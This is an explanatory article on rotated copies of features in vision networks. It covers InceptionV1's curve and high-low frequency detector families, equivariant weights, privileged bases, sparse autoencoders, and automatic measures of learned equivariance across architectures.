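# Rotated copies of features in vision networks, and whether a network's features form a unique basis

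## Features, image symmetries and two meanings of rotation

A neural network that classifies photographs often learns rotated copies of a feature, which detect the same visual pattern at different orientations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described this effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier in which ten neurons detect curves, each at a different orientation. A set of features that are all transformed versions of one pattern is called a feature family. These copies make it harder to list the features a network represents, because ten curve detectors could count as ten features or as one feature with an adjustable angle. It is also unclear whether a network's internal representation has one correct list of features.

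### Neurons and activation vectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers, called feature maps. For the first layer these are the red, green and blue values of the image; for later layers they are the outputs of the layer before. The layer slides a small array of weights, a filter, across the stack. At each position it multiplies the filter entry by entry with the patch underneath and adds up the products. In the notation of Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, lightly adapted, filter $i$ produces at position $p$ the number

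$$[a \star \psi^i](p) = \sum_{q}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(q)\,\psi^i_k(q-p),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the incoming maps and $\psi^i$ is the filter. The layer then usually adds a constant and applies a nonlinearity to each number separately. The most common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Since a filter applies the same weights at every position, interpretability researchers usually treat the filter and its nonlinearity as one neuron rather than thousands. The values of all the neurons at one position make up the activation vector $h$. A layer of $n$ neurons therefore has an $n$-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron.

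### Features as directions

The field has no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. Counting every function of the input as a feature is too loose, because "cat plus car" would then be a feature just as "cat" and "car" are. Counting only properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network may use a property nobody has noticed yet. They used the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted it was slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer a geometric definition, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model handles that concept.

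In all but the loosest of these usages a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most methods add an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has its own fixed direction $w_i$ in activation space and that the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i c_i\, w_i,$$

with $c_i$ measuring how strongly feature $i$ is present. A neuron that detects one thing cleanly is the special case in which $w_i$ lies along an axis. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, not as a law.

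An $n$-dimensional space can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero on 90% of inputs, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

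Overlapping features can interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three unit-length directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, then measuring the activation vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. So superposition works well for features that seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large trained language models. Researchers directly observe neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can arise in other ways.

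### Sparse autoencoders

If features do not line up with neurons, reading the neurons one by one will miss them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first as sums of a few directions from a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder computes a list of $m$ numbers, usually many more than $n$, and a decoder turns them back into an activation vector:

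$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction $\hat h$ is a constant plus $\sum_i z_i d_i$. In the original design $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Counting the nonzero entries would penalize density more directly, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. With L1, the SAE could lower the penalty without making $z$ any sparser by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of each column $d_i$ at one.

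A popular alternative, TopK, drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the others to zero. This also avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations even of features that are clearly present.

A latent is one unit of the SAE, together with its direction and activation. The dictionary is the full list of these directions. Leask and colleagues define a latent as a learned feature of the SAE rather than of the data, which leaves open whether latents match anything the original network uses.

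### Groups, orbits and equivariance

Describing copies exactly requires the mathematics of symmetry. A group is a set of transformations in which performing any two in a row gives another member, doing nothing is a member, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) gives the full axioms, including the rule that bracketing doesn't change the result of a long combination. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. An item's orbit is the set of everything it becomes under the group. Under these rotations, an L-shaped corner has four members in its orbit, while a straight line has only two because a half turn gives the same line back.

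Write $x$ for an image, $g$ for a transformation and $f$ for the part of the network that computes the representation. Then $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

for every image and every transformation in the group. Transforming the image first and then computing gives the same result as computing first and then transforming the representation. The $g$ on the right need not be the same operation as the $g$ on the left: one acts on pixels, the other on activations. If it does nothing to the activations, so that $f(gx)=f(x)$, the representation is invariant. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance the more useful property inside a network, since invariant features discard the information needed to check whether parts stand in the right arrangement.

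Translation is the classic example. If the incoming maps are shifted by $t$, the layer computes $\sum_q a(q-t)\,\psi(q-p)$, omitting the sum over maps. Replacing $q$ by $q+t$ gives $\sum_q a(q)\,\psi(q-(p-t))$, which is the old output at position $p-t$, so the output has also shifted by $t$. In practice this is only approximate, because images have borders, as *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) points out, and because many networks downsample between layers.

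A convolutional network is not automatically equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same map as rotating the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original image, and then rotating the result. After an image is rotated by 90 degrees, a filter for horizontal lines therefore detects the lines that a filter for vertical lines would have detected in the original. A network with only one of these filters no longer detects the same lines after the rotation. If it has every rotated copy of the filter, the stack of maps is equivariant as a whole, although no single map is. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are approximately equivariant in this way, since rotating the image around a position shifts the pattern of activations along the row of detectors. Olah and colleagues add that a network could also be equivariant without any transformed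 copies of neurons.

### Turning the image and turning the axes

"Rotation" can mean turning the input image. In this literature it can also mean turning the axes of activation space, which leaves the input unchanged and describes the same activation vector in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues explain this second meaning with word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights applied to them by $M^{-1}$, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the coordinates have changed.

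Shi and colleagues illustrate how rotating a code can affect neurons with an example in which two neurons each respond to a different feature. After the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly, so the mixed responses come only from the coordinate system.

Rotating an image can have different effects in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one measuring the strength of a horizontal line and the other that of a vertical line, and an image gives the activation vector $(a,b)$. A quarter turn of the image changes the vector to $(b,a)$. Swapping the two values reflects the activation plane across its diagonal rather than rotating it.

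Suppose instead that the two neurons have no nonlinearity and measure how fast brightness increases towards the right and towards the top. An edge of strength $r$ whose brightness rises in direction $\theta$ gives the activation vector $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$. Rotating the image by an angle $\alpha$ changes this vector to $(r\cos(\theta+\alpha),\ r\sin(\theta+\alpha))$, so the activation vector rotates in its plane by the same angle as the image. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, each neuron's new value is a weighted sum of both old values, not just the other neuron's old value.

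These two forms are closely related. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) sets out the standard result that when a group acts by reordering coordinates, a change of axes can split the action into simpler pieces. For example, a layer might have four copies of a corner detector, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with activations $y_1,\dots,y_4$. A quarter turn of the image moves each value to the next neuron. This rotates the pair $(y_1-y_3,\ y_2-y_4)$ by 90 degrees in its plane, leaves the sum of all four values unchanged, and flips the sign of $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4$. So the same layer can look like four rotated copies in one set of axes, and like an invariant feature, a rotating plane and a sign-flipping direction in another.

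### Why the neuron axes are special

Nothing in a purely linear layer would favour one of those descriptions over the other, but a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately does. Exchanging two values and then applying ReLU gives the same result as applying ReLU first, and *Steerable CNNs* (2016) notes that this holds for every reordering and every function that acts on each neuron separately. The order does matter when the plane is rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating $(0,1)$ gives $(-1,0)$, which ReLU converts to $(0,0)$, and later weights cannot recover the lost value. Applying ReLU first leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, and the rotation then gives $(-1,0)$.

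*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studied which linear maps can pass through a nonlinearity in this manner. For ReLU, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that only reorderings of neurons combined with positive rescalings of individual neurons can, which excludes general rotations of the axes. According to *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), reorderings are the only group actions compatible with arbitrary nonlinearities of this kind. A layer built to preserve image rotations exactly through any such nonlinearity must therefore represent a rotation of the image as a reordering of neurons, which requires rotated copies of features.

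Coordinate axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages features to align with the axes but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues note that features may still lie off the axes, and superposition pushes them there. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such activation functions produced only a tendency towards alignment.

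A sparse autoencoder does not use the neuron axes. If we rotate every activation vector and rotate the encoder and decoder weights to match, the reconstruction error and sparsity stay the same. The autoencoder's latent space does have a privileged basis, because ReLU or TopK acts on individual latents. Any preference for one list of features over another comes from the sparsity of those latents.

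### What a canonical basis would be

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is no alternative version of the list, nothing is missing from it, and no entry breaks down into smaller ones. The layer with two line detectors shows that a list can be complete without being unique. One list of its features is "horizontal line" and "vertical line", with values $a$ and $b$. Another, up to scale, is $a+b$ and $a-b$, roughly "how much line there is" and "which way it runs". A quarter turn swaps $a$ and $b$, which leaves $a+b$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $a-b$. Both lists are complete, since either rebuilds every activation vector exactly. Sparsity can help choose between them. An image with one horizontal line needs one entry from the first list and two from the second. This favors the first list if single lines are common,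 but much less so if the images are full of grids.

Atomicity is harder to judge for rotated copies. "Curve at 36 degrees" may be an atomic feature, or it may be a point on a continuous range of orientations that the network represents as one object. Using a fixed method on fixed data also doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points to SAEs that produced different dictionaries when researchers retrained them on the same activations. Whether a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data and method determine it up to trivial changes such as reordering, therefore needs a separate argument. For a vision network with many rotated copies, the question is whether any one list of directions is canonical and, if none is, what researchers are counting when they report how many features the network has.

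## Rotated copies among the neurons of InceptionV1

The first detailed evidence for rotated copies in InceptionV1 comes from Circuits, a series of articles that researchers, mostly at OpenAI, began publishing in the online journal Distill in March 2020. They examined individual neurons in a version of the network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in the series, gives curve detectors as one of its main examples of a feature family.

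The researchers put these families together by hand from neurons that seemed to belong together. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly and at a feature visualization, an image that an optimizer builds from random noise to activate the neuron as much as possible. Their catalogue of the first five layers covers 1,056 neurons, and they described its groupings as ad hoc. They suspected that some families were real, but many others were categories of convenience or groupings in which they had little confidence. So a resemblance between feature visualizations isn't enough to show that two neurons are copies.

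### The rotation test

To test whether neurons are rotated copies of one another, the researchers took photographs that strongly activate one neuron, rotated them in small steps, and recorded the responses of all the neurons in the supposed family. If the neurons detect the same pattern at different orientations, the first neuron's response should fade as the photograph turns, while the response of the neuron for the next orientation rises. This test is stricter than comparing the photographs that best activate each neuron. Two neurons could both respond to curves but require different textures or colours, and then the second would not respond when the first neuron's photographs reached its orientation.

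Write $r_i(\theta)$ for the response of neuron $i$ to a pattern at orientation $\theta$. A plot of this function is the neuron's tuning curve. A set of neurons are exact rotated copies if their tuning curves are all shifted versions of a single curve $r$,

$$r_i(\theta) = r(\theta - \theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the orientation at which neuron $i$ responds most strongly. With ten evenly spaced neurons, $\theta_i$ is $36^\circ \times i$, and therefore $r_i(\theta + 36^\circ) = r_{i-1}(\theta)$. After a turn of 36 degrees each neuron has the value that its neighbour had before.

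A turn of 18 degrees does not correspond to any reordering of the neurons. A curve that was at one neuron's preferred orientation now lies halfway between the preferred orientations of two neurons and activates both equally. So even a perfect family of ten is exactly equivariant only to turns by multiples of 36 degrees.

InceptionV1's curve detectors approximately passed this test. Each tuning curve has a single, roughly Gaussian bump around one orientation. As one neuron's response falls to zero, the next neuron's response begins.

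### The ten curve detectors

The ten neurons are in layer mixed3b, the last of the five layers in the catalogue. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. According to Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In*, they respond slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve and when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

Photographs don't come with labels for orientation or radius, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied both properties systematically. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing the shape's fill or colour made little difference. Tight curves activated each neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tight curve turns through more directions along its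 length, and a full circle contains an arc at every orientation.

The neurons also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might detect any shape pointing the right way. To check this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines and rounded the corners in stages. A neuron responded weakly when one line ran along the tangent of its curve, and more strongly when both lines fitted the curve as well as an angle can. Each stage of rounding raised the strongest response. The partial response to edges therefore looks like the low end of a graded response to curvature.

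In the same drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The smooth bumps in the tuning curves hide this sensitivity, so the formula for exact copies can describe the general shape of the responses but probably not their fine detail.

Curve detectors are inactive most of the time on ordinary photographs. One of the ten, neuron 379, was active in about 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU was about −200, and positive values were exponentially rarer the larger they were. Straight lines and images without arcs mostly gave values near zero, as did some curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's best orientation. Curves rotated further gave the most negative values. If all ten neurons behave like this one and are evenly spaced, a clean curve activates two or three of them, because each covers about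 90 degrees and they are 36 degrees apart.

One of the researchers also sorted by hand more than 800 image patches, drawn from across the neuron's range of activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Strong activations corresponded reliably to curves, but weak ones were much more mixed. Weak activations are also so much more common that most patches labelled as curves would fall in the weak or silent range, partly because of labelling errors. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, to measure its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. The researchers considered this measure conservative, because strong activations may matter even more to the network than their size suggests. On further analysis, they also found faint curves in many of the patches not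 labelled as curves, so labelling errors may account for part of the remainder.

The family is also incomplete. The researchers' plot of the tuning curves has two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side, although they wrote that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. They pointed out that double curve detectors in the same layer, which each respond to curves at two orientations, partly fill the gaps. Olah and colleagues call such missing members "holes" and accept that a family with holes isn't exactly equivariant in the group-theoretic sense. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors at some of the missing orientations.

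Curve detectors in the neighbouring layers behave differently. In conv2d2, two layers before mixed3b, some neurons respond to sets of small concentric curves and, more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers called these weaker responses echoes. Echoes persist in the next layer, mixed3a, and disappear in mixed3b. The researchers thought that most curve detectors in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, were better described as detectors of particular objects. One responds to an upward-facing curve and to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

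### High-low frequency detectors and other families

Curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision network, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of neurons that nobody had predicted. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers in sharp focus against a blurred background. The neurons also respond to changes of texture within one object, such as the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

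Schubert and colleagues tested the family with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check that the result didn't depend on one pair of textures. Each neuron responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees.

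A full circle is necessary here because turning the pattern by 180 degrees swaps the detailed side and the smooth side. A straight line looks the same after a half turn, so a family of line detectors repeats after 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues report that edge detectors also repeat after 180 degrees, which implies that these neurons respond the same way whichever side of the edge is darker. Detectors for hatched textures, whose lines cross at right angles, repeat after 90 degrees. In general, if a pattern looks the same after a turn of $360^\circ/m$, its distinct copies fit within a range of $360^\circ/m$. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) interprets the families of curve-detecting neurons that repeat after 180 degrees as reading a second harmonic of orientation, a signal that completes two cycles while the image turns once.

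In addition to rotated copies, InceptionV1 has neurons that detect the same feature at different sizes or in different hues. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Some families of neurons vary in hue, or in both hue and orientation.

Olah and colleagues found that in the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and pairs of left-right mirror images become common. Their examples include dog snouts, a person standing beside an animal, and S-shaped curves. Mirror pairs are a separate kind of copy, since no rotation in the plane turns an S into its mirror image. The shift from rotated copies to mirror pairs is an impression from inspecting neurons rather than a count, and the researchers inspected neurons near the input much more thoroughly. In his 2020 conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah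 estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

The researchers studied dog heads in more depth than any other mirror-image case. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced two sets of neurons through three layers, one for heads facing left and the other for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in one set inhibit those in the other through negative weights. Both sets then feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The network could have reached the same result more simply by checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced two separate pathways. Olah also reports that when the group removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is causal evidence that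 the network relies on the separate copies, at least for this pair.

The members of some other families are more loosely related. InceptionV1 has neurons for dog heads with short snouts and others for dog heads with long snouts, as well as matching pairs for humans and dogs. No simple operation on pixels lengthens a snout, and such changes need not combine and reverse like the members of a mathematical group. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that these cases wouldn't normally count as equivariance, but think they are essentially the same phenomenon.

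### How the weights rotate

If a layer contains rotated copies, the weights that produce them should be rotated copies too. Let $W_{a\to b}(q)$ be the weight that connects neuron $a$ in one layer, at offset $q$ from the centre of the filter, to neuron $b$ in the next layer. Let $R$ be a rotation of the image plane, and write $Ta$ for the copy of $a$ rotated by the same angle. If $a$ responds to all orientations equally, then $Ta$ is just $a$. The connection between the layers is equivariant if, for every pair of neurons and every offset,

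$$W_{Ta\to Tb}(Rq) = W_{a\to b}(q).$$

Rotating the image around the centre of the filter moves the activation that $a$ had at offset $q$ to offset $Rq$ in $Ta$. The condition gives this activation the same weight in the sum for $Tb$ as it had in the sum for $b$. The two sums therefore contain the same products, and $Tb$ takes the value that $b$ had before the rotation.

Olah and colleagues found that the trained weights of InceptionV1 approximately follow this rule. The weights can't follow it exactly at most angles, because a filter is a square grid and only quarter turns move every grid point onto a grid point. There are three cases, depending on whether the neurons in the earlier layer, the later layer or both have an orientation.

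**From invariant to equivariant.** High-low frequency detectors show how a network can build oriented neurons out of parts with no orientation. Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights from conv2d2 to these detectors and found that most of the strong ones came from the same two groups of neurons each time. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. To check that the groups were real, they used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of weights by a few shared patterns. Here it gives

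$$W_{a\to b}(q) \approx u_a H_b(q) + v_a L_b(q),$$

where $u_a$ and $v_a$ cannot be negative and measure how far the earlier neuron $a$ belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. These numbers are the same for every detector $b$. Only the spatial maps $H_b$ and $L_b$ differ from one detector to the next, and they rotate with its orientation. Where one map is positive the other is negative, so each detector adds up fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and subtracts the reverse.

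The researchers then tested the two groups on artificial textures of a single frequency. The neurons' responses depended on the frequency and only slightly on the orientation, which confirms that the orientation of the detectors comes from the spatial arrangement of the weights. At least one neuron didn't clearly fit this pattern. It already responds to a contrast between textures on its two sides, so it could have passed on an orientation of its own, but its weights suggested that the network uses it as another detector of fine detail. The architecture may also have made the factors easier to find, because InceptionV1 passes the signal between these two layers through a small number of channels, which encourages shared patterns. But the researchers recovered similar factors from networks without this bottleneck.

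**From equivariant to invariant.** The reverse arrangement removes orientation. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to green on one side and purple on the other, and they come in rotated copies. The next layer combines them into neurons that detect a green spot surrounded by purple, or a purple spot surrounded by green. The green side faces the centre all the way round the edge of a green spot, so a neuron can detect the spot by adding up the responses of the contrast detectors, each taken at the position where its green side faces inwards. As the orientation of the contrast detector changes, its weights rotate around the centre. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

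A network can also discard only part of the orientation. In mixed3b, eight of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors help detect boundaries. A detector for vertical boundaries, for example, receives strong positive weights from both the neurons that respond to fine detail on the left and those that respond to it on the right. Schubert and colleagues found that later neurons often treat the two directions alike. So a family that covers 360 degrees in one layer can feed a family that repeats after 180 degrees in the next.

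**From equivariant to equivariant.** When the neurons in both layers have orientations, the weights between two neurons depend on the angle between their orientations. The curve detectors in mixed3b receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, through 5×5 filters. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show that if the earlier and later neurons have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the larger one. If the earlier neuron has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where the earlier neuron fits better.

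To show the symmetry, Olah and colleagues picked four curve detectors in each of two layers, spaced 90 degrees apart, and arranged the connections between them in a four-by-four table. The entries on the diagonal, where the orientations match, are excitatory. The strongest inhibition comes from neurons with the opposite orientation. The arc of positive weights turns by 90 degrees at each step down the diagonal. The researchers say they chose these eight neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so the table illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how well the whole family fits it. The published weights are also a simplification, because the researchers multiplied the weights together and left out the ReLU in the intermediate step between the two layers.

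### Curve detectors built by hand

Orderly weights might explain only part of how a neuron works, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding in *Curve Circuits* by writing a set of curve detectors themselves. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network's. The result has around 50,000 parameters. Olah describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons across five layers, with a small Python program that filled in the weights.

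The hand-built network begins with Gabor filters, which respond to a small patch of light and dark stripes at a particular angle. The next layer combines these into short pieces of line, and further layers combine the pieces into lines and small curves, and then into full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights run along the tangent of the shape the new neuron detects. Every stage consists of rotated copies, so understanding the connections for one orientation is enough to work out the others by rotation. According to the Alignment Newsletter, this leaves about fifty times less to understand.

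Cammarata and colleagues tested the hand-built and natural neurons on artificial curves, and the two responded approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm, which has rotated copies at every stage, is enough to produce the natural neurons' tuning curves.

The reconstruction doesn't show that the algorithm fully accounts for what the trained network computes. The hand-built detectors are less robust than the originals when colours and textures vary, so the natural circuit must contain something they lack. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had already noted that the curve detectors have many small incoming weights whose role they didn't understand. Some of these weights could differ between members of the family. Olah and colleagues also warn that one neuron in any family may have slightly different connections or a small exception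 in its behaviour, which a researcher who studies only the shared template would miss.

### A network forced to have sixteen rotations

Designers can also build rotated copies into a network. To find out whether such a network learns the same features as one that develops copies by itself, Olah and colleagues trained another network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. Its architecture forced half of the neurons into sets of sixteen copies, each rotated 22.5 degrees from the next, and forced the other half to respond equally to all orientations. The network still learned during training which patterns to detect.

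In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, several of the large families from InceptionV1 reappeared among the neurons with sixteen copies. They included detectors for curves, boundaries, divots (sharp curves sticking out of an outline) and places where fur parts in a particular direction. The researchers regarded this as a successful prediction, which mattered to them because people doing this kind of qualitative research may be fooling themselves. The network was constrained to have rotated copies, so the evidence is which patterns had them. If the original families had been accidental groupings of unrelated neurons, there would be little reason to expect the same patterns among the constrained network's sets of copies.

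The researchers judged the match between the two networks only qualitatively, by comparing what the neurons detect. They also made no effort to tune the constrained network, and they describe its test accuracy as "abysmal" without giving a figure. An equivariant network that classifies images well may learn different features. The experiment also does not explain why an ordinary network learns rotated copies when nothing in its architecture requires them.

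## How widespread the copies are and why training produces them

Researchers found the rotated copies in InceptionV1, a network from 2014, by sorting its neurons by hand. Several groups have built automatic measures of learned equivariance to find out whether other networks also learn rotated copies. Networks without rotated copies can still score well on some of these measures, because a layer can change predictably when the image turns without having a separate neuron for each orientation.

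### Equivariance with or without copies

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They looked for a linear map $M_g$ that predicts the activations for a transformed image from the activations for the original,

$$f(gx) \approx M_g\, f(x),$$

with the same map for every image $x$. In one test they rotated the images by 90 degrees, inserted a linear layer at one point in the network, and trained only that layer to compensate for the rotation. Without the extra layer, the rotation raised AlexNet's error rate from 43% to 75%. A compensating layer after the first convolutional layer brought the error down to 44%, and one after the fifth brought it down to 53%. So a linear map can undo the rotation almost completely in the early layers, and less completely in the later ones.

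A successful map doesn't imply rotated copies. Raw pixels have a perfect map, since a quarter turn only moves each value to another position, yet no pixel has an orientation. The structure of the map is more informative, because each row of $M_g$ would need only one nonzero entry if every neuron had an exact copy. When Lenc and Vedaldi limited the number of entries in a test with vertically flipped images, they got the best predictions for AlexNet's early layers with 25 entries per row. This suggests mixtures of features or imperfect copies rather than exact ones.

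Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output departs from equivariance as the image starts to turn. For rotations, the Lie derivative of a network $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\Big|_{\theta=0}\, \rho(\theta)^{-1} f(R_\theta x),$$

where $R_\theta$ rotates the image by the angle $\theta$ and $\rho(\theta)$ is the change that the researchers expect in the output. A classifier's scores shouldn't change at all, so in that case the Lie derivative is simply the rate at which the scores change. The researchers averaged its squared size over many images for each of 410 trained classifiers. More accurate classifiers had smaller derivatives. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and have no built-in equivariance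 to shifts of the image.

A small derivative is not evidence of copies either. A classifier that used only the average colour of an image would have a derivative close to zero, because rotation hardly changes the average. For layers inside a network, Gruver and colleagues assumed that each neuron's map of activations rotates with the image and that no values pass from one neuron to another. In a family of rotated copies, values do pass between neurons, and the measure counts this as an error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested the Lie derivative measure on networks with exact rotation equivariance built in, and it did not detect the symmetry in any of them.

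### Matching neurons with their copies

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, searched for copies directly. They gave a network a rotated photograph and recorded the activation map of one neuron $c$. They then gave it the original photograph, rotated the activation map of every neuron in the layer, and looked for the best match:

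$$E(c,g) = \max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(gx)_c,\ g\,f(x)_{c'}\big).$$

If the best match is a different neuron $c'$, the two are copies, because $c'$ responds to the original pattern as $c$ responds to the rotated one. But the best match can also be $c$ itself, which means the neuron responds to the pattern at both orientations. The researchers therefore calculated a separate invariance score for each neuron. The evidence for copies is the amount by which equivariance exceeds invariance.

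A small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits showed much more equivariance than invariance to rotation in its early and middle layers, so it had learned rotated versions of features in different neurons. In all six ImageNet models tested with the same measure, equivariance exceeded invariance by more in the early layers than in the late ones. Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, had some of the highest scores before the final layers. The ImageNet results are the closest thing to a replication of the InceptionV1 result across architectures, but they are average correlations and don't identify any families of rotated features.

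The score can also be too high, because the best match among hundreds of neurons can be fairly good by chance. It can be too low because the method works only for quarter turns. In a family of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, a quarter turn corresponds to two and a half steps, so even a perfect family would have no exact match.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested whole networks, but only for mirror images. They flipped every filter in a trained network from left to right, reordered the flipped network's neurons so that their responses best matched those of the original neurons, and averaged the weights of the two networks. If every filter is symmetric or has a mirrored twin, the two networks are almost identical after the reordering, and averaging preserves accuracy. If not, averaging blends unrelated filters and accuracy falls. They called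 the relative loss of accuracy the GCNN barrier, after group equivariant convolutional networks, which have the twins built in. Reordering is the right operation because ReLU permits only reorderings and rescalings of neurons.

The merged network lost 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points of accuracy for two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Earlier work had found a loss of about 20 points when merging two separately trained ResNet-50s. When Bökman and Kahl added a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its mirror image, the relative loss fell to about half a percent. In the first layer of a smaller network trained with this penalty, every filter was nearly symmetric or had a close mirrored twin. These results are good evidence that ordinary convolutional networks contain mirrored copies of features, but not that they contain rotated ones.

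### Vision transformers and self-supervised models

Most of these measurements were made on convolutional classifiers that are several years old. Many current vision models are transformers, and many are self-supervised, meaning they train on images without labels. A transformer turns each patch of the image into an activation vector and processes all the patches with the same weights.

Bruintjes and colleagues tested one vision transformer and one MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches. Both had less rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the convolutional networks, but the vision transformer had the most of all six models after its final pooling step. The method may partly explain the low intermediate scores. Each transformer block adds its output to the activation vector without applying a nonlinearity to the sum, so the entries don't form a privileged basis. A measure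 that compares entries one by one could miss copies that lie in other directions.

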